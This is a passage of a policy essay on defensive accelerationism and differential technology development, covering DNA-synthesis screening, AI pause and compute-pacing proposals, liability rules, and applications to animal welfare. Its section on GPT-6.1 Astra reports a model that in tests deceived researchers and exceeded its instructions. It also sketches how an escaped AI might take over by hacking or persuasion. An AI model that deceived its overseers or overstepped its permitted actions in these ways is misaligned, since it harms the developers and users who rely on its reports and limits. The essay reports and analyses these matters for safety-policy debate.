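Gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order, shows how the two approaches would work. Scientists first built the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002. The DNA cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 today, according to *How to secure the DNA supply chain* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer and the requested sequence. Suppose someone now invents a cheap machine that lets any laboratory print long genes overnight, without placing an order.

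The safety technology would be screening built into the machine to stop it from printing dangerous sequences or working for an unknown buyer. Sandberg points out that comparing each request with a list of known pathogens is not enough. IFP's *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers* treats such machines as a computer security problem, because an attacker might tamper with the machine itself. It also identifies gaps in the existing rules.

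Early detection, such as sequencing the viruses in sewage, would be the defensive technology. It works even if the attacker used an older machine or the outbreak is natural. A substitute would give researchers what they need without the ability to print a virus. Many laboratories, for example, want a gene only to make a particular protein, so a company could send them the protein instead.

A regulator following Sandbrink and colleagues would consider keeping the machine off the market until the screening worked, and paying for detection in the meantime. A defensive accelerationist would also want detection, but would worry about a central register of everyone who buys DNA. Cryptography can reduce this conflict. SecureDNA, a free screening service, compares orders with a list of hazards in encrypted form, which keeps the order hidden from the service and the list hidden from the customer.

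Defensive accelerationism cannot settle whether to delay machines that make synthetic genes. Vaccine researchers also need these genes, so a long delay would slow some defensive work. But IFP warns of a "risk window" in which AI makes advanced biology accessible to many more people before adequate defences exist, and it expects vaccines and protective equipment to take years. Mandatory screening seems the best compromise, because it places little burden on honest buyers and would provide protection during part of that window. Buterin could support screening as a product safeguard, but somebody would have to enforce it against manufacturers who would rather sell machines without it.

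### Three objections to both

Anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies are developed has to predict their effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described why this is difficult. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will cause. By the time they know, firms and habits depend on it, so it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this "Collingridge dilemma" as the basic challenge of controlling risk.

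Experts have failed to foresee very large effects of research. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, studied how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors let him publish the work because they saw no value in it, and that American engineers later used a translation to help develop the stealth bomber. *What rough beast*, a study of how better DNA synthesis might affect both attack and defence, calls the record of forecasting in science and technology policy "particularly dismal".

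Sandberg thinks a danger is easier to predict when it follows from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Physicists knew before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. People could also foresee that better language models would help scammers, since weaker ones already could. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to learn from accidents.

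Nielsen is less confident. Some well-informed people tell him brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, and others say they are obviously dangerous. He thinks existing technologies are often easier to judge and offers fire-resistant building materials as a clear case of reducing risk. Yet builders once used asbestos for fire resistance. He recommends repeated, independent reviews of whether a line of work still deserves its label, which seems right.

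Going slowly is another reply to Collingridge. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which society learns about a technology by using it on a limited scale, and regulators adjust the limit as evidence comes in. In an extension of the model, people may also find a way to make a harmful technology safe. The rate at which they succeed, λ(l, t), depends on the scale of use l and the time t, and stays the same or falls as the scale grows. Waiting then lets people learn more and solve problems while the problems are small. This reply suits Bostrom's version better than Buterin's, because somebody has to set the limit and stop others from exceeding it.

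A second objection is that research spills over from one use to another. Funding vaccine research may reveal how viruses evade immunity, and slowing virology may delay vaccines. In Clancy's model, faster science as a whole improves the ratio of defence to attack, which implies that people may not need to sort technologies at all. This result depends on attackers staying well behind.

The best way to avoid helping attackers is to choose projects close to their final use. An air filter or a better screening program helps an attacker much less than a new theory of infection does. Sandberg similarly argues that technological fixes tend to work when they act directly on the problem, people can agree on how to measure success, and engineers can improve something that already exists. He expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are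 indirect and mixed. If he is right, it will be harder to apply to AI as a whole.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually, because a gap between a danger and its remedy can do great damage. If a technology carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year until a defence is ready, a ten-year gap carries a risk of about 18 percent and a one-year gap a risk of 2 percent. Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. The technology that arrives first may also attract investment and set standards, which makes it harder for a safer rival to catch up. Others doubt that the order matters much if everything arrives in the end, and Bostrom himself conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology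 could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. This objection holds only where no defence will ever work, because changing the order then only delays the danger.

### Choosing which uses of AI to speed up

Recent proposals distinguish between applications of AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought call for faster work on selected applications. They favour tools that help people understand fast-moving events, help rival groups negotiate, or address particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research. They argue that people can get these tools sooner by preparing the data, computing power and products each one needs, instead of waiting for general models to improve.

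This partly answers the objection about spillovers. A good set of forecasting questions helps someone build a forecasting tool but does little for an attacker. Automated safety research is a harder case, because an AI that can run experiments to make models safer can probably also run experiments to make them more powerful.

IFP has taken a similar approach. *The Launch Sequence*, its 2025 collection of project proposals, includes a plan to use AI to rewrite important open-source software in a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. Removing whole classes of flaws at once would be attractive when maintainers cannot keep up with fixing them one at a time.

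*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, focuses on who gets a capability first. It proposes "differential access" to AI for cybersecurity. Developers would offer low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and by default deny the most dangerous to everyone except selected defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembled the strictest of these options. Differential access is a form of differential technology development, but it conflicts with decentralisation in the same way Glasswing did.

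*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about relying on defence while governments regulate AI only lightly. If advanced AI is widely available, defenders need an adequate defence against every weapon of mass destruction it might help people build, which the paper calls "a very strong requirement". Even with a 90 percent chance of success in each of five independent fields, defenders would have only a 59 percent chance of succeeding in all five. The paper accepts that faster defence could still avert some risks, and it suggests surveillance as one possible way to cover the rest, if it can be designed to limit abuse. A follower of Bostrom can also hold back any technology for which no defence is in sight, not only the most advanced AI.

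## How it differs from precaution and pauses in AI

Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies is hard to follow before anyone knows which technologies are dangerous. The precautionary principle is a rule for that stage, and it has a weak and a strong form.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, governments may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it is real. Governments endorsed a version of this at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must show that a technology is safe before anyone may use it, much as a group of scientists and campaigners proposed in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. With AI, the weak form would let a government demand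 safety tests of a model that has harmed nobody. Under the strong form, a company could not release the model, or perhaps even train it, until it had shown that the model was safe.

Buterin can accept the weak form of the precautionary principle, since his soft pause is a precaution against a danger he considers possible but far from certain. His complaint about deaths from delayed treatments counts against the strong form.

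### Inaction and irreversible harm

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, set out the standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Taken literally, the principle rules out every option, because inaction carries risks too. A government that keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe leaves patients exposed to the disease in the meantime, and nobody can prove that the delay is safe either. Sunstein thinks people who find clear guidance in the principle are usually looking at only one of the risks.

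Defenders of precaution reply that irreversible harm is different, because people can correct other mistakes later. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of doing harm worth 500. Launching it now has an expected value of 40, which is better than never launching it. But suppose a year's delay would reduce the benefits by 5 and reveal whether the technology is harmful. Waiting would then have an expected value of 85.5, because people would launch the technology only if it was good. If they could instead withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 20, launching now would have an expected value of 88 and be better than waiting.

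In this example, waiting is worthwhile because the harm is permanent and people learn something during the delay. The second condition is often harder to meet. When the American senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Patel thought a pause might make an AI takeover more likely. Supporters of a pause can answer that they would use the time to do safety research, install defences or negotiate a treaty, but each of these takes a different amount of time.

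A pause might also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress now depends on a surge of investment, that a pause would end the surge, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent pause strange. She compares it to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

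Grace's argument is stronger. Investors abandoned AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back when the technology improved. Even wolajacy expects computer chips to keep improving during a pause, which would make a restart cheaper each year. A long delay would still harm people who die of diseases that AI might have helped cure, but unlike extinction, it would not be permanent.

### When defences will not be ready

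The objection that impressed Buterin most came from AI safety researchers, who said there was too little time to build the protective technologies he wanted. They thought the world could build all of them in fifty years, but they expected AI as capable as humans in about three years and superintelligence about three years after that. Air filters, vaccines and secure computers would not be ready by then, they argued, so somebody would have to slow down the dangerous work.

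Buterin thought superintelligence might take five years or fifty, and he did not adopt their forecast. He asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and only five years remained.

Evidence from 2026 makes the shorter timetable more plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at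 Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). But if the estimate is about right, AI capabilities that were four years away at the old speed are two years away at the new one, while replacing the control systems of a power grid still takes as long as it did before.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubt that defences could cover every weapon AI might help people build, because some, such as biological weapons, look much easier to make than to defend against.

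Barnett and Scher prefer an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They expect it to lead to a "Halt", an international moratorium that lasts until researchers have good reason to believe they can proceed safely, which might take decades. They rate light regulation as carrying a high risk of misuse and of losing control of AI, and a medium risk of war. They rate all three risks as low under a Halt. These ratings are judgements, and they depend on countries agreeing to the Halt, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. They also describe the Halt as an incomplete strategy that would delay the benefits of AI.

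Buterin thinks defence can help even against an AI that has escaped human control. To take over, he argues, such an AI would have to hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Better security, cleaner air and tools for checking information would make each of these harder. These defences are worth building whatever else people do, but they might not be ready in three years, so he proposed two ways to gain time.

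### Making someone pay for the damage

Buterin thought that AI regulation, like most regulation, can be too closely tailored to the technology of its time. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought that armed forces were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and that governments would exempt their own forces from any safety rule.

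Legal liability avoids the problem of outdated thresholds because it depends on the damage, not on how the model was built. Buterin would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI does. If users had to pay for harm, they would want tools that follow their instructions closely, and developers would have less reason to build independent agents. User liability would also give companies little reason to keep their models closed or spy on their customers.

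Some users are too poor or too hard to trace to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Buterin would therefore also hold AI developers and companies that run AI as a service liable, since they have more money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is. He is less worried than some critics about the effect on open-source models, because he expects the most powerful models to stay closed. He suggests as a general principle that companies may give up control of what they build, but those that keep control should have to use some of it for public purposes.

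His most original proposal is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable for the harm it causes. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would have to pay. Owners everywhere would then have a reason to secure their computers and biological equipment in advance, including with defences they already have but don't use. The rule would also punish some victims of crime, and a small hospital with old equipment might be unable to afford to comply, so courts would need some standard of reasonable care.

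Buterin admits that liability does not restrain armed forces or others above the law. Liability is also limited by what the defendant can pay, a problem he mentions only for individual users. A company worth $1 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage can lose at most 1 percent of that sum. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but no insurer could cover the end of civilisation, and no court would survive to enforce a claim.

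### A switch with three keys

The soft pause is a fallback in case liability is too weak. It would cut the world's computing power at a critical moment, such as when an AI close to superintelligence begins to do things that could lead to a catastrophe. Buterin thinks a pause of a year or two would be very valuable, because people can do far more in a year when they believe they are in an emergency than when they feel safe.

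One way to prepare is to make owners register industrial AI hardware and prove where it is. Buterin also describes a more advanced method:

1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into every new piece of industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops or phones.
2. Once a week, the hardware needs signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.
3. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.
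4. The same signatures work for every device, so nobody can authorise one machine without authorising all of them.

The last step is meant to stop governments from exempting their armed forces. A government that ordered companies to switch off their data centres could quietly leave its own running, but shared signatures would leave it no practical way to do so with approved hardware. Buterin adds that inspectors could check machines at random, and that few people would tolerate having to connect a home computer every week, which would discourage governments from extending the scheme to everyone.

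A country that makes its own chips could leave out the lock, so the scheme still needs a treaty and factory inspections. The scheme is also meant to relieve a shortage of time, but it would take years to design the lock, test it against hackers and replace the machines already in data centres, which don't have it.

Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body had a one in a thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 14 percent. Any of the three could also threaten to withhold its signature to get its way on something else. Accepting two signatures out of three would reduce both problems, but one body could no longer stop the machines alone.

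Buterin calls liability and the soft pause temporary stopgaps, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. His pause is meant to give people time to build defences, while MIRI's Halt is meant to give them time to learn how to build AI safely. A two-year pause could satisfy people who expect air filters and secure software to be enough, but not people who think nobody understands how to control a superintelligence.

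### How much a cut in computing power would achieve

Buterin considered the soft pause robust because AI quality had depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

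Both statements can be true because companies use computing power to train finished models and to run the many experiments that show them how to train the next one more cheaply. A pause that slows those experiments also slows the improvement of algorithms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes it possible to estimate the effect. In this model, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the speed of software progress is proportional to

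L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for research. If labour stays the same, cutting C by 90 percent reduces progress to about 35 percent of its former speed, and cutting it by 99 percent reduces progress to about 13 percent. A two-year pause would then allow as much software progress as eight or nine normal months in the milder case and three in the stricter one.

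That greatly affects how long the pause stays effective. Suppose better algorithms normally make training five times as efficient each year. At that speed, training would become 25 times as efficient in two years, which more than cancels a tenfold cut in computing power. At 35 percent of that speed, it would become only about three times as efficient. The true slowdown might be greater, because AI now does part of the research labour and runs on the same chips. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for such an expansion lowers the estimated share of the recent acceleration due to AI itself from METR's 80 percent to less than half. Tadepalli takes this as support for rules that restrict computing power for research.

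However, cheating has become harder to detect. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, as 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By a rough calculation, 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022, could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this undermines agreements that rely on watching large data centres, since a smaller, unwatched one might be enough. A reply to the post points out that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have taken more. Even so, inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites than they would if each new model needed a giant data centre.

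The soft pause would also hurt defenders. Maintainers who use AI to find and repair flaws in their software would lose most of their computing power just when Buterin wants them to work hardest. He does not discuss this problem. An exemption for defensive work would help, but the shared signatures are meant to make exemptions impossible.

### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. In tests, though, it deceived researchers more than earlier models had and was more willing to go beyond its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to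 Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI was applying the rule that a model must pass safety tests before release. The rule worked in this case and was a small burden compared with stopping all development. It is a mild form of precaution, because a developer must meet a standard but need not prove that nothing can go wrong. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI but finds it worrying that a private company made the decision alone. A company under more financial pressure could set a lower bar, and nobody outside the company could stop it.

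A rule about release also doesn't cover how a company uses a model internally. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last far more capable than any model it sells. A company can use such a model to write code and develop its successor without releasing it. If the model tends to exceed its instructions, the company's own systems are the first at risk.

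Supporters of a pause would point out that shelving GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI's progress by weeks, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If every leading company had stopped training more capable models, researchers would have had more time to find out why GPT-6.1 deceived people and whether the cause was likely to return. OpenAI did pause work on some models over similar concerns, as Jackson notes, but its competitors had no obligation to do the same.

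Followers of defensive accelerationism would assume that someone will eventually release a model with the same faults. Once anyone can download it, no company can shelve it. They would want software that gives an AI agent access only to the files and programs it needs, and computers that can withstand an agent that tries to get more access. These protections would help no matter who built the model, but they give OpenAI no rule for deciding whether to release its own model. Liability would give OpenAI a financial reason to hold back. Buterin might also share Jackson's discomfort, since he criticised OpenAI's directors in 2023 for making a momentous decision based on secret information.

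It is unclear whether a case like this would trigger the soft pause. Buterin mentions warning signs from an AI close to superintelligence, but doesn't say who decides whether a sign is serious enough. GPT-6.1 could be seen as such a sign or as an example of ordinary testing at work. Three international bodies with different interests would probably disagree, and under his scheme one refusal to sign would stop the machines.

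### Pause proposals at the end of 2026

The leading companies have begun to discuss slowing down, which they call "pacing". In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models' capability and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He would measure capability partly by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks this is a much better measure than computing power, because so much recent progress has come from using it more efficiently.

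Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave honestly. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss a model that became much more capable, or more deceptive, in that stage.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, including those used only inside a company. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimates how much such measures would delay AI.

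| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| The same rule with 14 days | About 2 weeks |
| A six-week delay to one large training run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and the first two rows assume that companies apply the rule to every improvement. The last row shows that postponing a training run achieves little if the experiments continue, which fits Kaplan's account of where progress comes from. Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed, the group would have research resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing its lead.

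In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a way to slow research without switching off the chips. Companies would log how they use their computing power, auditors would check the logs, and a cap would limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, while 51 percent of computing power goes to serving customers. By Greenblatt's formula, that cut would slow software progress to about 58 percent of its former speed if labour stayed the same. This is much milder than the soft pause, but it would let defenders keep their tools, and a government could begin with chips companies already own.

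The cap depends on a workable definition of research that makes AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases towards the cap, because they expect companies to try to relabel their work. They say that counting everything a company does would be simpler but would leave no computing power for safety research and keep outsiders from using the models. They value outside access partly because it spreads power, a concern they share with Buterin.

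Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company pause its capability research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if the others do not follow. This partly answers the objection that a company that pauses will fall behind, because it would risk only a limited part of its lead. The company could still lose months, and it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really slowing down.

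Buterin's November essay against plan C puts him closer to these proposals than he was in 2023. He asks whether a plan would still be good if everyone followed it, and a race by every company that considers itself responsible fails this test. Alexander has since replied that he would also prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, and that his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). The two disagree mainly about what to do if the bargaining fails.

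EconoTimes reports that Buterin also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would divide a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, among several countries. No organisation would hold the whole model, so a company like OpenAI could not run or release it alone. In the same essay he sympathises with companies that publish their weights for anyone to download. Both arrangements prevent one company from having exclusive control of a model, but dividing the weights makes a pause easier, because the holders can stop the model by refusing to cooperate. Publishing them makes a pause harder, because nobody can recall the weights and only limits on hardware would restrict how many copies people run.

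## What defence could mean for animals

Nobody appears to have published a full-length case for applying defensive accelerationism to animals. Buterin's essays contain only occasional sentences on the subject. In May 2026 he gave 64 ether (about $147,000 in Ethereum's currency) to the Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to animal charities. Live Bitcoin News' *64 ETH, Shrimp Welfare, and Why Vitalik Is Dead Serious* reports that he called the suffering of farmed animals one of the "larger blights on humanity" and thought that better farming and synthetic food could end factory farming this century. The report does not mention defensive accelerationism.

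*Stratified Safety*, a post on a discussion site for effective altruists, explicitly connects defensive accelerationism to animal welfare, but only in a few paragraphs. Its main subject is the harm that AI might do to animals. It opens with a 26-storey pig farm in central China that relies on sensors and cameras and slaughters more than 1.2 million pigs a year. It then compares protection to a castle, where the moat is laws that stop companies from building harmful systems, the walls are technical work on how AI behaves, and the keep is whatever helps society withstand the systems that get through.

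Defensive accelerationism is the "guiding principle" of this castle metaphor, on the grounds that technology will advance anyway, so advocates should put defences first. According to a footnote, animal advocates have left the question of what those defences should come before "pretty unexplored". The metaphor also fits farms badly, because the animals live inside a castle owned by the people who profit from them.

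The rest of the case has to come from writers who argue in a similar way without using the name.

### The techno-optimist case

The fullest version is *How to Be a Techno-Optimist for Animals* (Yaman, 2024), by the founder of Innovate Animal Ag, a think tank that works with farmers to introduce new technology. Yaman argues that industrial farming made meat, eggs and milk cheap and safe, partly by harming the animals. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on someone who takes no part in the sale. Competition discourages farmers from reducing it. If an egg from a roomier barn costs two cents more to produce, the farmer who builds the barn may lose customers to one who does not.

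Robert Yaman compares this to air pollution and climate change. The comparison explains why even farmers who like animals keep them in poor conditions. It also fits one of Buterin's premises, that whoever cheats on a restraint gets ahead, since a country that bans cages may end up importing eggs from caged hens. A factory can clean up its smoke, a by-product, and still sell the same steel. Technology can similarly remove some of the harm to farmed animals, such as pain at slaughter, but it can't remove the killing as long as the product is the animal's body.

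Yaman then argues that asking people to give up meat has failed. He describes both veganism and regenerative agriculture, a return to older methods in which animals enrich the soil, as "degrowth" because they sacrifice abundance to avoid its harms. According to surveys he cites, almost 90 percent of Americans find many standard farming practices unacceptable, but 96 percent regard diet as a personal choice.

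Other polls seem more encouraging. *Longtermism and animal farming trajectories* cites one in which 49 percent of Americans supported a ban on factory farming and 47 percent a ban on slaughterhouses. Far fewer than 47 percent of Americans avoid meat, so many of the respondents who supported a ban also buy meat. In November 2024, Denver voters rejected a slaughterhouse ban by nearly two to one, which supports Yaman's doubts about persuasion.

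However, Yaman says little about rules for producers, which require neither a change of diet nor a new machine. One such rule concerns eyestalk ablation, which Buterin drew attention to when he announced his gift. In this practice, shrimp hatchery workers cut or crush part of a female's eyestalk to make her breed sooner. Aquatic Life Institute's *High leverage systemic change for aquatic animals* reports that, after the institute's campaign, the Global Seafood Alliance agreed to end the practice by 2030 in the hatcheries it certifies. The rule covers about 150 hatcheries and 1,900 farms. These are the campaigners' own figures, and the deadline is still years away.

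Yaman's alternative is to do for farming what engineers and investors did for clean energy. His main example is in-ovo sexing, which finds the sex of a chick inside the egg. Hatcheries kill about 6 billion male chicks a year because egg producers have no use for them, and in-ovo sexing could prevent this. He also mentions devices that stun fish and other aquatic animals before slaughter, and cameras with software that monitors the welfare of farm animals. He admits that nobody can yet build a large-scale system in which every animal is free from hunger and distress and dies quickly, or list the technologies it would need. By his figures, animal farming receives less than 3 percent of agricultural venture capital, so there is plenty of room for more investment.

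A defensive accelerationist would notice that Yaman does not say which technologies should come later. Sensors that detect lameness in hens can also make it easier to run a 26-storey pig farm, and more investment in animal farming overall could speed up both uses. Yaman also does not discuss decentralisation. His essay therefore includes only part of Buterin's strategy, though it shares Buterin's optimism about technology.

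### Would cheaper energy help?

*Why the Animal Welfare Movement Should Embrace Energy Abundance*, a 2026 post, extends the argument from particular devices to the energy supply. It argues that people will abandon factory farming when they have something better and cheaper, not because of a sudden moral awakening. Using AI to help develop replacements and growing cells in carefully controlled vessels will probably take a great deal of energy. Slowing the growth of energy supply would therefore delay the replacements, and animals would suffer in the meantime. The post argues that advocates should support many sources of energy, and expresses scepticism about the more alarming claims about climate change.

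A reader replied that the post ignores efficiency. A producer needs a warm, clean vessel, and a better design can provide it with less energy. If a kilogram of cultivated meat took 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 10 cents each, the electricity would cost $3. Halving either the price of electricity or the amount needed would save $1.50.

The same reader claimed that substitutes, including cultivated meat, already use much less energy than the meat they replace. This is hard to establish for cultivated meat, because nobody makes it on the scale of ordinary meat. If the claim is true, it is an even bigger problem for the post, because farms would spend more on energy per kilogram than their competitors, and cheaper energy would reduce the farms' costs by more.

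The post concedes the main historical objection, which is that abundant energy freed many working animals from pulling carts and turning mills but also made it possible to confine pigs and chickens indoors on an enormous scale after the Second World War. It concludes that energy is "a powerful amplifier" and that people have to steer it towards replacing factory farms. That is a reason to support particular uses of energy, but only a weak reason to support more energy in general.

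### Solar panels, whale oil and slavery

Yaman and the energy post both use history to argue that technology can end a harmful practice. Yaman writes that climate activists spent years failing to tax carbon or shut down fossil fuel companies, and that solar panels, batteries and electric cars were the better solution. But governments created much of the early demand for solar panels. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity, which helped manufacturers grow and cut their costs. Buterin's account of solar power, which gives public concern much of the credit, is closer to what happened.

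Cheap solar panels also do not close coal plants by themselves. The New Republic quotes a 2017 paper by Richard York of the University of Oregon, who warned against assuming that a new resource will "suppress use of a formerly dominant resource". At the time of the article, wind and solar power had mostly added to the world's energy supply instead of replacing fossil fuels. A plant-based burger could likewise add to what people eat without reducing the number of chickens farmed.

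York's own example was whaling. Whalers killed more whales after kerosene lamps became available around 1850, despite a popular story that petroleum saved the whales by replacing whale oil in home lighting. Resilience's *Why Oil Didn’t Save the Whales* (2020), by Chris Smaje, a farmer and former social scientist, reports that whalers killed more than 8,000 sperm whales in 1950, over three times as many as in 1850. Blue whales had been too fast for sailing ships, but whalers killed about 6,000 a year around the First World War and nearly 30,000 in the 1930–31 season, after the invention of the factory ship. Chemists had also created new demand by finding ways to turn whale oil into margarine. Ford School's *Whale oil* adds that steam, diesel engines and radar prolonged the industry, and that sperm whales faced extinction by the 1960s.

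Kerosene probably did help to end the American trade in lamp oil, but it was not the only cause. *Whale blubber and horse manure* notes that whale oil production began to fall about a decade before the fleet reached its largest size, because whalers could not find enough whales. The American Civil War then kept many ships in port, and kerosene had captured much of the market by the time the war ended. Some writers still defend the popular story. Breakthrough Journal's *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* quotes the historian Louis Stotz, who wrote in 1938, only seven years after the record season for blue whales, that petroleum had given "life to the few remaining whales".

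Most commercial whaling stopped only after governments agreed to a ban in 1982. Smaje says substitutes for almost every whale product had existed long before then. The Breakthrough article describes a critic, Conway, who disagrees about spermaceti, a wax from the heads of sperm whales, and argues that the technology to replace it came after a ban. On either account, the law brought about a change that the market had not. Smaje also credits protesters, diplomacy and the shortage of whales, but doesn't claim to know how much each contributed. The shortage matters when comparing whaling with farming, because farmers breed as many chickens as they can sell.

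The energy post similarly argues that machines helped end slavery by reducing the need for forced labour in important industries, which allowed long-standing moral objections to become law. It also calls the abolitionist movement "indispensable". But machines increased the demand for slave labour as well. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, made cotton much faster to clean, and mechanised mills bought more and more of it. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Slavery there ended through a war and a constitutional amendment. Enslaved people also escaped, rebelled and described their treatment in print, but farmed animals cannot influence lawmakers in these ways.

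Working horses are a better example for the techno-optimists. Cars, lorries and tractors replaced most of them in rich countries without people having to change their minds about horses. Buyers had a strong reason to switch, since an engine could do far more work. Meat substitutes will need a comparable advantage in price or taste, and they have to compete with a subsidised industry. *Why alternative proteins needs a strong animal rights* cites an estimate that the American government spent $7.5 billion on subsidies for livestock and seafood producers in 2023, about ten times total public and private spending on alternative proteins.

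Some people worry that replacing factory farming with cheaper substitutes could have lasting bad effects. *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming* argues that when cars replaced horses, humanity lost a chance to treat animals better for moral reasons and at some sacrifice. People who stopped farming chickens only because something else was cheaper might go on harming animals wherever no substitute existed. In *The moral limitations of in vitro meat*, Levinstein and Sandberg also see moral limits to cultivated meat, although they consider it a clear win for animal welfare. The worry is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to delay a substitute that works, because farmed animals would suffer in the meantime.

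*The progress studies mindset for advancing animal welfare* offers a version of the techno-optimist argument that fits these cases better. It argues that progress for animals is not inevitable and depends on advocacy and effective institutions as well as invention.

### Where the comparison with defence fails

Buterin's strategy is to give people the means to protect themselves. In his 2025 essay, he describes the goal as preserving "human agency". He wants people to be free from interference and to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. A farmed animal could benefit from the first but not the second. It is still a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally whether or not it can act for itself.

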